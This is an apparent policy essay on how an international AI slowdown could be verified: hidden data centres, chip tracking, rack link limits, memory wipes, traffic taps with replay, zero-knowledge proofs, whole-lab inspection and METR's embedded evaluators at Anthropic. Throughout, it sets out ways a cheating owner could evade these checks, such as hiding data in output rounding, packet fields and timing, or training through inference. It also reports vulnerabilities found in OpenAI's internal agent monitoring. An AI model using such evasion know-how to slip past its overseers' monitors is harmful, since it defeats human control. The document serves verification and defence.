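Electricity records can also help inspectors find hidden data centres, which use a lot of power at a steady rate, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern of use as data centres, and US officials have identified 137 of them, including sites of up to 500 MW. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, 500 MW would run 500,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre using less than about 0.1 MW would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors also need the utilities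 to cooperate, and a site with its own generators might not appear in utility records.

Putting the chips under the sea would be an elaborate way to defeat both kinds of search. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at a depth of about 35 metres. It would draw 150 to 200 MW, but a current of only 0.17 metres a second could carry away enough heat to keep the surface warming within 0.3°C, which is hard to tell from natural variation. Microphones might pick up the hum of its electrical transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but they would usually have to be inside the other country's territorial waters, where ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency.

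Building and repairing the cluster would be much harder to hide than running it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables required. Satellites can track these ships. Large training runs also need constant attention. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines and deliveries attract little notice.

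A project could also split its chips among many buildings. With 500,000 chips, it would need 50 sites of 10,000 or 500 sites of 1,000. Smaller sites would be harder to see from above, but each would need staff, deliveries and a network connection to the others. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that inspectors who found one site could trace its traffic to the rest, and that such an operation would be highly unlikely to remain secret. MIRI drafted the halt treaty and so has an interest in that conclusion, and its argument assumes that inspectors may enter a suspected site. In 2024, however, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be too easy to hide AI chips among other computers, and recommended tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for buildings.

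### People, intelligence and chips that report their location

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three checks that need little new technology. It also gives reasons for caution about each. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are, so a small team of trusted officials is less likely to produce an informant than a project with hundreds of contractors. Interviews work only if some interviewees lie badly or contradict each other.

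Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit sources and break into computer systems without the other government's consent. IFP recommends that US agencies develop these methods to monitor compute. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing how it got it, which makes its accusations hard for other countries to assess.

Combining detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. In a hypothetical case where three independent checks each have a 40% chance of finding a site, there is a 78% chance that at least one finds it. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an underground site with its own power supply and a few loyal staff could evade satellites, utility records and whistleblowers all at once.

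Chips could also report where they are. A chip would answer signals from several servers at known positions, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted that key could have another device answer from the declared address while the real chip worked elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be safe from a determined state.

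One estimate is that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop, and then more than a year to make up most of the stock. Adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips might take one to two years of development and another year of production. Workers can fit that equipment only to chips they can physically reach, so location reporting can help keep declared chips in place but cannot find chips hidden before the fitting began.

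### How large a covert project could be

The AI Futures Project has published the most specific estimate of how many chips could escape. Its median estimate is that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before a deal like Plan A, could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence, with an 80% range from 0.1% to 1.4%. This assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan well, and it does not account for the chance of finding the project later. The group thinks an American covert project could be about as large but has studied that case less closely.

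The 0.1% at the bottom of the range is the optimistic case for inspections. Both numbers are judgments about a policy no government has tried. Even the median is one-sixth of the share Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already moved to China, so it depends heavily on the registry and inspections working as planned.

In one branch of the group's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. About half of the world's chips are doing AI research, so the covert project has one chip for every 200 in open research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, and open research works like a single project, the covert project moves about 7% as fast as open research. It would need 14 months to match one month of open progress. If speed were proportional to compute, it would need 200 months.

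Leaked algorithms would speed up a covert project. Under Plan A all research is public, and one of the plan's authors estimates that 38% of total progress would reach covert projects in a usable form. The share would be 24% with filtered publication and 7% with the strictest secrecy. These estimates assume that algorithms and data provide half of all progress and training compute the other half. A covert project that could advance at 7% of the open speed on its own would reach up to 45% with a 38% leak. It would still fall further behind while open research continued.

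A long pause changes this. Once open research stops, there is nothing new to leak, but the covert project's slow work is the only progress anyone is making. At 7% of the earlier speed, it would gain less than two months of progress during a two-year pause and about eight and a half during a ten-year pause, slightly more than the group's highest estimate of the current US lead over China. The danger depends on where the project starts. A project that earlier leaks had brought level with the frontier would move ahead at once, while one that began 12 months behind would need 14 years to catch up.

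The group says that by 2040 new technology, such as reliable lie detectors, would let each side confirm that no covert project exists. It also thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of this size even without such tools. A pause that began sooner could not rely on this technology.

The project's absolute size also matters, because an amount of compute that is trivial next to the open projects of 2029 would still be a serious breach of a strict halt. At half an H100's peak speed each, 500,000 chips would pass the halt treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 67 minutes and finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under five days.

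Suppose the parties decided that they could tolerate 500,000 hidden chips and no more. As the world's stock grew, inspectors would have to account for an ever larger share of it:

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Share that 500,000 hidden chips represent | Share inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 200 million | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| 2 billion | 0.025% | 99.975% |

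The smallest stock is close to the one that existed at the end of 2025. With 200 million chips, a 1% counting error would be 2 million chips, four times the tolerance. If Kokotajlo's 99% still held at that size, the other 1% would also be 2 million chips. Most of those would probably belong to universities and small firms with nothing to hide, but inspectors could not ignore them.

Better algorithms would further reduce the number of hidden chips that an agreement could tolerate. If the operations needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year and the methods leaked, after two years about 56,000 hidden chips could do what had taken 500,000. A ban on algorithmic research would slow this progress. If development continued openly, a fixed percentage might be a more sensible tolerance, because the declared projects would benefit from the same algorithms and keep their advantage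 in chips.

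## Checking what the declared chips are used for

After inspectors count a data centre's chips, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. Most proposals for a slowdown let developers keep serving customers, so the owner has to prove that it is running finished models and not training new ones. It will want to do this without showing its models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its research methods or its customers' messages to an inspector acting for a rival company or country.

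Training and inference tend to draw power in different patterns, so measuring electricity use would be a simple check, but an owner can change the pattern. In one demonstration, Anthropic's Claude Fable scheduled a real training job so that a graph of the chip's power use over time roughly traced the outline of a reclining man. More robust checks look for things that training needs and inference doesn't. Racks of chips that train a model together constantly exchange large files of numbers, and the model in their memory changes. Racks that serve users mostly receive and send short pieces of text, and the model stays the same.

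The checks only need to slow training on declared chips, not prevent it, until those chips are about as useful to a cheat as the undeclared ones. If 0.1% of compute is in undeclared data centres, the optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's range, that takes a 1,000-fold slowdown. At the group's median of 0.5%, it takes a 200-fold slowdown. Going much further would achieve little, because most of the remaining danger would come from the undeclared chips. These figures assume that training speed is proportional to compute.

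### Limiting the links between racks

Racks in a data centre connect to a very fast network, which carries the files they exchange during training, and a slower one, which carries users' prompts and the model's answers. The AI Futures Project proposes physically removing the fast network, which most inference could do without. The slower network could still carry much of the training traffic, so inspectors would also have to cap how much data each rack can send and receive.

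If a model has a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, a full update is one terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would take about 28 hours to send it.

The right cap depends on what customers need to send. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which is based on about a week of research, estimates from Google's traffic in late 2025 that a rack of 100 chips takes in about 20 kilobytes of text a second, and suggests a cap of 100 kilobytes a second. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from Lucid Computing, a startup that develops such checks, allows 125 megabytes a second so that users can also send images.

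| Speed of a rack's link | Time to send one terabyte | Where the speed comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes a second | 2.5 seconds | Today's fast cables between racks |
| 125 megabytes a second | 2.2 hours | A cap with ample room for images |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | A cap with some room above typical text traffic |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | A cap close to the minimum for text |

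If a rack calculates an update in 10 seconds and then spends 28 hours sending it, training is about 10,000 times slower. But some training methods avoid most of the sending by having each rack train its own copy of the model for many steps, then send a compressed summary of the changes. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed each one 146-fold. With the same settings and a cap of 10 megabytes a second, each rack would train a trillion-parameter model for 5 minutes and then send data for about 46 minutes, so training would be only about 10 times slower.

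That is far short of 200-fold, though nobody knows whether the method works with the thousands of copies that a leading developer's data centre would need. Covenant-72B's developers trained 20 copies at once.

Lucid Computing tries to close this gap by limiting memory as well. Its design divides a data centre into pods, for example one rack of 72 chips, that are just big enough to run the largest current models. A single training copy of a model ten times larger would need the memory of 36 to 71 pods. Most training methods that exchange little data need each site to hold a full copy, so the pods would have to exchange data at every step. A router would also send each incoming request to a random pod, which makes it hard for one pod to reach a specific other pod.

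Lucid Computing estimates that training the larger model under these limits would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times. At 350 times, a run that normally takes 69 million chip-hours would take about 24 billion, or almost four years on 720,000 chips. An AI model produced this analysis, and no one has yet tested the design against a determined cheat. The slowdown could fall to about 25-fold if the owner assigned pods to routers, so the design has inspectors assign them at random and reshuffle them regularly.

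Developers would have to change how they serve customers. To browse the web or run code, a pod would have to send a short request to a separate machine, which would carry it out and return the result as a new prompt.

Link limits are weakest against reinforcement learning, because the model generates attempts at tasks through inference, which needs little communication between racks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a developer could generate attempts on its declared chips and calculate the updates to the model on a small hidden cluster. Lucid Computing's estimates also exclude training that fits within one pod. Link limits alone might slow the growth of the largest models while leaving developers free to improve existing ones.

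According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, any one of three stronger measures would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

- memory wipes every few minutes
- replay that lets less than 0.01% of a server's output carry hidden data
- proof that approved inference accounts for more than 95% of the servers' computation or memory

### Wiping the memory

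Training methods that communicate little rely on each rack keeping its own updated copy of the model. A memory wipe destroys that copy. The owner overwrites everything stored in the rack, proves it has done so, and reloads a model from an approved list. The approved model can arrive over a fast channel that carries nothing else, so the link limit doesn't delay it.

Wiping a rack's memory makes a limit on its link speed more effective, because the rack must then receive more data to resume training. A rack that keeps its memory needs only the latest changes to the model, which compress well, but a wiped rack is back at the approved model and needs every change since training began. Together, these changes may be nearly as large as the model itself, so sending them for a one-terabyte model could take up to 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. If inspectors required a wipe more than once a day,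 the next wipe would come before the rack had received all the changes. Smaller models need more frequent wipes, because a three-gigabyte model takes only five minutes to send at that speed.

An inspector can't just ask a machine whether it is empty. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, tested a method called proof of secure erasure, which works in four steps:

1. The inspector sends the machine a random starting value.
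2. The machine uses it to calculate filler data, which it writes to every storage location it can reach.
3. The inspector asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply.
4. The inspector checks the replies. A correct reply within the time limit shows that the filler was in storage, so nothing else could have been there.

The method works only if the machine can't recalculate the filler on demand. Amodo Design's processor could perform about 41,000 of the necessary calculations in a millisecond, so the engineers designed the filler to require at least 65,536. The owner also has to wipe all the rack's memory at the same time, because otherwise they could move data to a part not yet wiped and then move it back.

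The engineers tested the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of the newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, but that wiping its disks too could take more than 24 hours. The disks are slow because they can't sustain their advertised speed. One drive advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 over a full terabyte.

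By one reading of the results, the wipe would also miss more than 100 terabytes in a full rack, mainly spare capacity that disks hide from the computer. That is enough for a hundred copies of a one-terabyte model. To reliably remove a model as small as one gigabyte, a wipe would have to miss less than about 0.005% of the rack's memory.

Moving the disks out of the racks would solve much of both problems. Amodo Design is also considering writing to several disks in parallel and wiping only part of a system each time. It expects a stripped-down operating system to leave less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) unwiped. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up about 3% of a rack's time. That is little enough to make daily wipes practical against the training of very large models, but the process is still much too slow to repeat every few minutes.

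### Recording the traffic and replaying a sample

Replay checks the work itself. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, record what goes into and comes out of a group of racks. If the declared model really produced the recorded outputs, running it again on the same inputs should give the same results. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that would do this in five steps:

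1. Record. Taps copy all traffic between the racks and the outside, and the owner stores it.
2. Commit. The taps calculate a hash of each batch of data and send only the hash to the inspector. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and from which nobody can practically reconstruct the data.
3. Sample. The inspector later picks hashes at random. For each one, the owner puts the original data into a sealed room in the data centre, along with a record of the model and settings it used.
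4. Recompute. Computers in the room run the declared model on the recorded inputs.
5. Compare. The computers check the new outputs against the recorded ones. If they match, the inspector learns only that the sample passed.

The owner fails the test outright if it can't supply data that matches a hash. If the data matches but the outputs differ, the owner may have run another program or given false settings, or a machine may have malfunctioned.

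The inspector already holds the hashes when choosing the sample, so the owner can't rewrite its records to pass. Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat has to evade future tests as well as current ones. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* says tapped traffic could prove that a data centre serves users only with approved models and runs no unreported training.

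Recording at the edge of a data centre is cheap because relatively little data crosses it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps there would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the fast cables between racks are harder to build and would probably have to record random samples.

### Why a small sample can deter a large violation

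Suppose the replay computers have 1% of the data centre's computing power, and replaying a piece of work costs ten times as much as doing it originally. The inspector can then check one computation in 1,000. The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many false computations it needs:

| False computations | Chance that the inspector checks at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
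| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If the data centre answers a million requests a day, 10,000 false computations are 1% of one day's work. An owner who used that 1% for training would almost certainly fail a replay. But a hundred false computations would probably go undetected, so the parties also need to limit how much work each one can contain.

As with spot checks on declared chips, the sample doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, running continuously, could check enough samples regardless of the site's total output.

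These odds assume that honest work always passes. But the same model can give slightly different results on the same input, because chips round numbers and the order of the calculations can vary. If inspectors tolerate small differences, an owner can hide information in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The calculation assumes that the chips are fully busy and the owner controls all of their output.

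Inspectors can remove most of this tolerance if the owner keeps better records. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* shows that replay on Nvidia hardware can match every bit, without slowing the original work, if the owner records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions and how the model was divided among chips. With standard software, the owner also has to record how many requests the chips were handling at once, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that gives the same result regardless of that number. The paper's method excludes one class of operations whose order of calculation is unpredictable.

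Some honest replays would still fail because of faults. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of pieces of work every day. If one honest replay in 100,000 failed this way, a million replays a day would produce ten false alarms, and a cheating party could claim that its own failures were among them. The parties would therefore have to measure the normal fault rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

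Replay also misses some work, because it covers only what crosses the taps. A rack could run a hidden job between requests and send nothing out until later. To detect this, inspectors could estimate how much compute or memory the recorded requests needed and compare it with what the chips can provide. A close match would leave little room for anything else. A close match is hard to achieve for computation, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and typically use less than half of their arithmetic capacity. The owner could fill the rest with dummy calculations, but that might slow the service considerably. Accounting for memory may be more practical, though developers have yet to demonstrate a robust version.

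### Building a tap that both sides can trust

The owner will worry that an inspector's tap might leak its data, and the inspector will worry that an owner's tap might report false hashes. A chip that both sides trust would solve this, but rival governments have no accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden functions. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any parts or changing its layout.

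Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway device that avoids the need for such a chip. It sits where the data centre connects to the outside world, hashes all traffic in both directions and sends the hashes to the inspector. Glass splitters copy the signals to both parties, so each can check the other's equipment by repeating its calculations. Because the splitters contain no electronics, both sides can inspect them under a microscope.

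The device also removes places where the owner could hide messages. Data packets contain fields that a sender can fill with arbitrary numbers, and the sender can also encode messages in the gaps between packets. The device overwrites those fields with random numbers that the two parties generate together, so that neither controls them, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. An owner could still signal by faking hardware failures, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about a kilobit a day. By far the largest remaining channel is the model's outputs, which could hide 40 megabits a second. Exact replay would have to close that channel.

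Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team working for a few months. They have simulated it in software but not yet built the hardware. The device prevents the owner from sending the results of hidden work out through the recorded cables, but it doesn't stop the work. It relies on guards and sensors to rule out any other connection, and it doesn't limit hidden messages going into the data centre.

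### Choosing who supplies the replay computers

If the inspector supplies the computers that replay the sample, it knows exactly which program they run. The parties can agree on a list of permitted models and inference code, so the inspector only has to check that the program is on the list. But these computers also handle the owner's weights and its customers' messages, which could leak. By one estimate, physical isolation could limit leaks to around a kilobit a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but secrets about algorithms are much smaller, and a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds.

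If the owner supplies the computers, its secrets are safer, but the inspector can't read the program. The owner could declare a training program as its "model", and replay would still reproduce the results. The inspector would know that the outputs followed from the inputs, but not whether the program was permitted.

Cankaya would put at least three sets of computers in the sealed room: one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data, and a verdict would leave the room only if their results matched. Each party would use its own simple computer to hand out the inputs and check the results, while ordinary AI chips did the heavy calculation. The AI chips would not be given the answer the owner had claimed, so a compromised chip could not simply repeat it. This setup greatly reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it. A machine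 could still leak one bit of information by deliberately returning a different result, so the parties would have to limit how many mismatches they accept.

### Separating training from inference by size

An inspector may be able to use the owner's computers for the check without reading the program. Reuter and co-authors (2026) argue in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* that inference naturally splits into small, separate pieces and that training a leading model can't be split this way. The inspector would check that the data centre's work consists of pieces with small inputs, small outputs and a limited amount of computation, all starting from the same frozen model.

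Replaying training takes far more input than replaying the answer to a prompt. Even a very long prompt of a million tokens is only about two megabytes. The replay computers would need a million times as much input to reproduce a model trained on a trillion tokens. An owner could try to divide the training into small steps, but each step starts from the state of the partly trained model. For a very large model, that state is 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the long prompt. The owner might compress it, but would have to shrink it by several orders of magnitude.

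Reuter and co-authors argue that a data centre couldn't pass their test while doing a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to evade it. Their argument is based on how training works, and engineers still have to show that the test works in a real data centre. The limits would also have to restrict replacement of the frozen model. An owner who could replace it every few minutes might be able to run reinforcement learning as a long series of permitted inference jobs.

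### Proving a computation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An owner could publish a hash of its model's weights, then prove that the model with those weights had produced a given token. The inspector would check the proof without seeing the weights, and neither side would need to trust the other's replay computers.

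The difficulty is that these proofs are slow to generate. In an experiment with very small models, proving that a model had produced one token took over a million times as long as producing the token. The experiment kept the model's weights secret, but not its design.

Proving only a random sample of tokens might make that overhead manageable. Suppose the owner sets aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs. If proving a token takes a million times as much compute as generating it, the owner can prove one token in every billion. If the inspector chooses those tokens at random after the model has produced them, an owner who cheats will produce about a billion false tokens, on average, before it has to prove one and fails. A billion tokens is only a few gigabytes of data, which is very little for a large training run.

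Specialists in these proofs pointed out that the calculation leaves out the context, the earlier text a model uses to produce the next token. A proof that has to cover every token in a context of 10,000 takes about 10,000 times more computation. The same budget would then cover only one token in 10 trillion, and a cheating developer could expect to get tens of terabytes past the check before being caught.

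One possible answer is for the owner to publish hashes of the intermediate results that the model stores as it reads, and then prove only the latest step. But those results are much larger than a token, about 30 kilobytes per step for one large model, so a billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes, equivalent to about 30 full updates of a one-terabyte model. Ordinary training needs thousands of updates, so even this computationally demanding form of proof could hinder it, but much less than the original calculation suggested. The proof software must also be free of errors, and mistakes in earlier systems have allowed people to prove false statements.

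Researchers are working to reduce the overhead. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) rejects the common view that such proofs are impractical for the largest training runs. If the paper is right, a developer could also prove that a permitted training run followed agreed rules, which would help in a slowdown that limits training without banning it.

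### How ready the methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a range of mechanisms and finds that most of those well suited to verifying a treaty are speculative or still need research, while those that governments could deploy now would be of limited use for verification.

Engineers have begun to build some of these checks. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps and replay on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies develop verification technology, so they have an interest in optimistic forecasts. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* at first left open whether anyone could install strong enough checks quickly, but later judged it feasible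 and expected some prototypes within months.

Even effective checks may not work for long. The same author estimates that the stronger measures would take around a year to install, and that developers would then need at least another year to find training methods that evade them. If AI systems were already speeding up research, developers might find such methods much sooner. An agreement would therefore work better if the equipment were ready before it began and inspectors could tighten the limits as algorithms changed.

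The table's readiness column is based on the tests and designs described above, and several of the costs are estimates for equipment that no one has built yet.

| Method | What it rules out if it works | Secrets exposed | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link limits | Training that needs frequent exchanges between racks, but not reinforcement learning within one | None | Cheap hardware, though developers must reorganise how they serve users | Uses existing parts; full designs untested against cheats |
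| Memory wipes | Building up a changed model over a long period | None | About 43 minutes per wipe without disks, over 24 hours with them | Early tests; too much storage left unwiped |
| Taps and replay on the inspector's computers | Large amounts of output that the approved model did not produce | Possibly weights, algorithms and user data, if the computers leak | Under 0.01% of the site's price for taps at its edge; perhaps 1% of its compute for replay | Pilot under way on one rack |
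| Replay on the owner's computers, with compartmentalisation | Work too large or too connected to be inference | Few | No estimate yet for a whole data centre | Proposed protocols |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Large amounts of output that the approved model did not produce | The model's design in current tests, but not its weights | Over a million times the original work for each token checked, and more for long contexts | Experiments on very small models |
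| Gateway device | Sending out hidden results through packet fields or timing | Hashes only | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration | Detailed design and software simulation |
| Accounting for compute or memory | Large hidden jobs that run alongside approved work | Depends on the replay method | Possibly slower service, if chips must do dummy work | No robust demonstration |

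## Inspecting the laboratories without giving away their secrets

A developer can make faster progress without adding chips any faster. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Inspectors who only counted Anthropic's chips could have missed the speedup.

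If an agreement limits algorithm research, post-training or AI-run research, inspectors need to see inside the laboratory as well as the data centre. Better algorithms begin as ideas and then appear in code, experiments and conversations between researchers. AI-run research and much of post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning, look like inference from outside. Someone has to read what a group of AI agents was asked to do to tell whether the agents are answering customers' questions or designing the next model.

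### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) proposes the most ambitious plan, whole-lab inspection. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk through offices and data centres, and would have read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security.

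An inspection would combine four kinds of work:

1. The company gives inspectors permission to read the monitoring systems it already runs. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments.
2. Inspectors rank computing jobs by size and audit the largest first, to see whether they are capability research.
3. AI agents search the remaining records for possible violations. These could be the company's own agents or outside ones that the inspectors trust.
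4. Inspectors question employees and examine the hardware.

Auditing the largest jobs first makes sense if dangerous work needs a lot of compute, but it gives a developer that wants to cheat a reason to split a project into small jobs, so inspectors would also need to check some small jobs at random.

With this access, they could enforce rules that chip checks cannot:

| Rule | What inspectors would look at |
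|---|---|
| No research run by AI without people | What the largest jobs are for, and how long agents work alone |
| A cap on the company's own use of its models | Compute that goes to internal inference |
| People make the high-stakes decisions | Whether an AI started a training run or authorised a release |
| Limits on post-training | Which abilities the training data targets, and how much the model improved |
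| Some data centres only run finished models | Physical changes to the site |

The post-training rule could allow some training, such as teaching a model to resist misuse or help with medicine, as long as the model's general capabilities did not rise much. Inspectors would have to judge how much of a rise is too much, which leaves more room for dispute than counting chips does.

An AI Frontiers essay argues that none of this needs new technology. It is replying to people who think a slowdown has to wait years for monitoring equipment that protects secrets and can withstand attacks by a state. People can read logs today, as the essay says, but inspectors also need to know that the logs are complete, and the company under inspection writes them. Whole-lab inspection relies heavily on the company's own records, while network taps and replay are designed for an owner who may falsify them. If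 the company's own AI agents do the searching, the company controls them as well.

Internal monitoring can have unintended gaps. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

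Employees could also withhold information. Five researchers could agree on a new training method over dinner and enter it in the code as a routine fix. A government that ordered a breach could also order employees to keep quiet about it. AI Frontiers compares hiding an unapproved training run to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is fairly convincing for a large run, which involves many people and weeks of logged work, but much less so for an idea that only a few people know.

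Inspectors would have no access to a classified site. Supporters of the plan respond that chip tracking limits how much compute such a site could hold, and that a refusal to admit inspectors to a known site would justify pressure, as it does with uranium enrichment plants. The first argument depends on an accurate count of chips. The second is weaker for AI than for enrichment, because both militaries have ordinary reasons to keep some of their computing secret, so a refusal would be little evidence of cheating.

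Laboratories hold secrets that matter to governments as well as competitors. The test logs of a model like Claude Mythos, for example, might list unpatched security flaws, and an inspector could take that information away just by reading and remembering it.

AI Frontiers replies that trade secrets leak anyway, so official access would add little to what a rival already learns. Researchers change employers and post breakthroughs on company message boards, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into networks. The argument may hold for much ordinary research, but Anthropic has behaved as though it has many secrets to protect. A leader would have no reason to hide its methods if rivals already knew everything useful.

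### Evaluators inside the companies

The nearest thing to whole-lab inspection so far is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In his September essay, Amodei asked every frontier company to admit a team of them, and committed Anthropic to do so whatever others did. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. He called this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

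Anthropic began to carry this out within about a month. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six evaluators received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details. The company is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

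This is considerably more than METR had before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written under the older terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have blocked publication of the review, but it made no redactions.

In September, OpenAI committed in the White House accord to use external auditors or evaluators. This commitment is looser, because an occasional audit could fulfil it. METR and Redwood's three-week exercise shows that OpenAI will let outsiders test a sensitive internal system. Permanent evaluators could notice changes between such tests.

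In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit. A law could prevent Anthropic from withdrawing evaluators' authority, and Amodei has proposed one that would require embedded evaluators. It would be harder to find enough people who understand frontier research and have no connection to the companies doing it.

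Auditors compare a company's claims with an agreed standard, but AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control, and researchers have no settled method for measuring it (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A slowdown agreement could avoid some of this difficulty by limiting things that are easier to define, such as how long a company waits before using a new model in research. If it limited the pace of progress, it would still need a way to measure that pace.

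### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has made the most detailed outside attempt to measure that pace. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. About nine of the eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced the new terms of access. METR did not have unrestricted use of the company's systems or unreleased models.

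Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The figures below compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
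| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it soon might. All of this concerns well-specified tasks, and progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower.

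Much of the evidence came from models the public had never seen, which matters for a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an observer with data only on released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Data from the unreleased models rule out that interpretation. A rival that judged compliance by watching product launches could therefore miss a doubling in speed.

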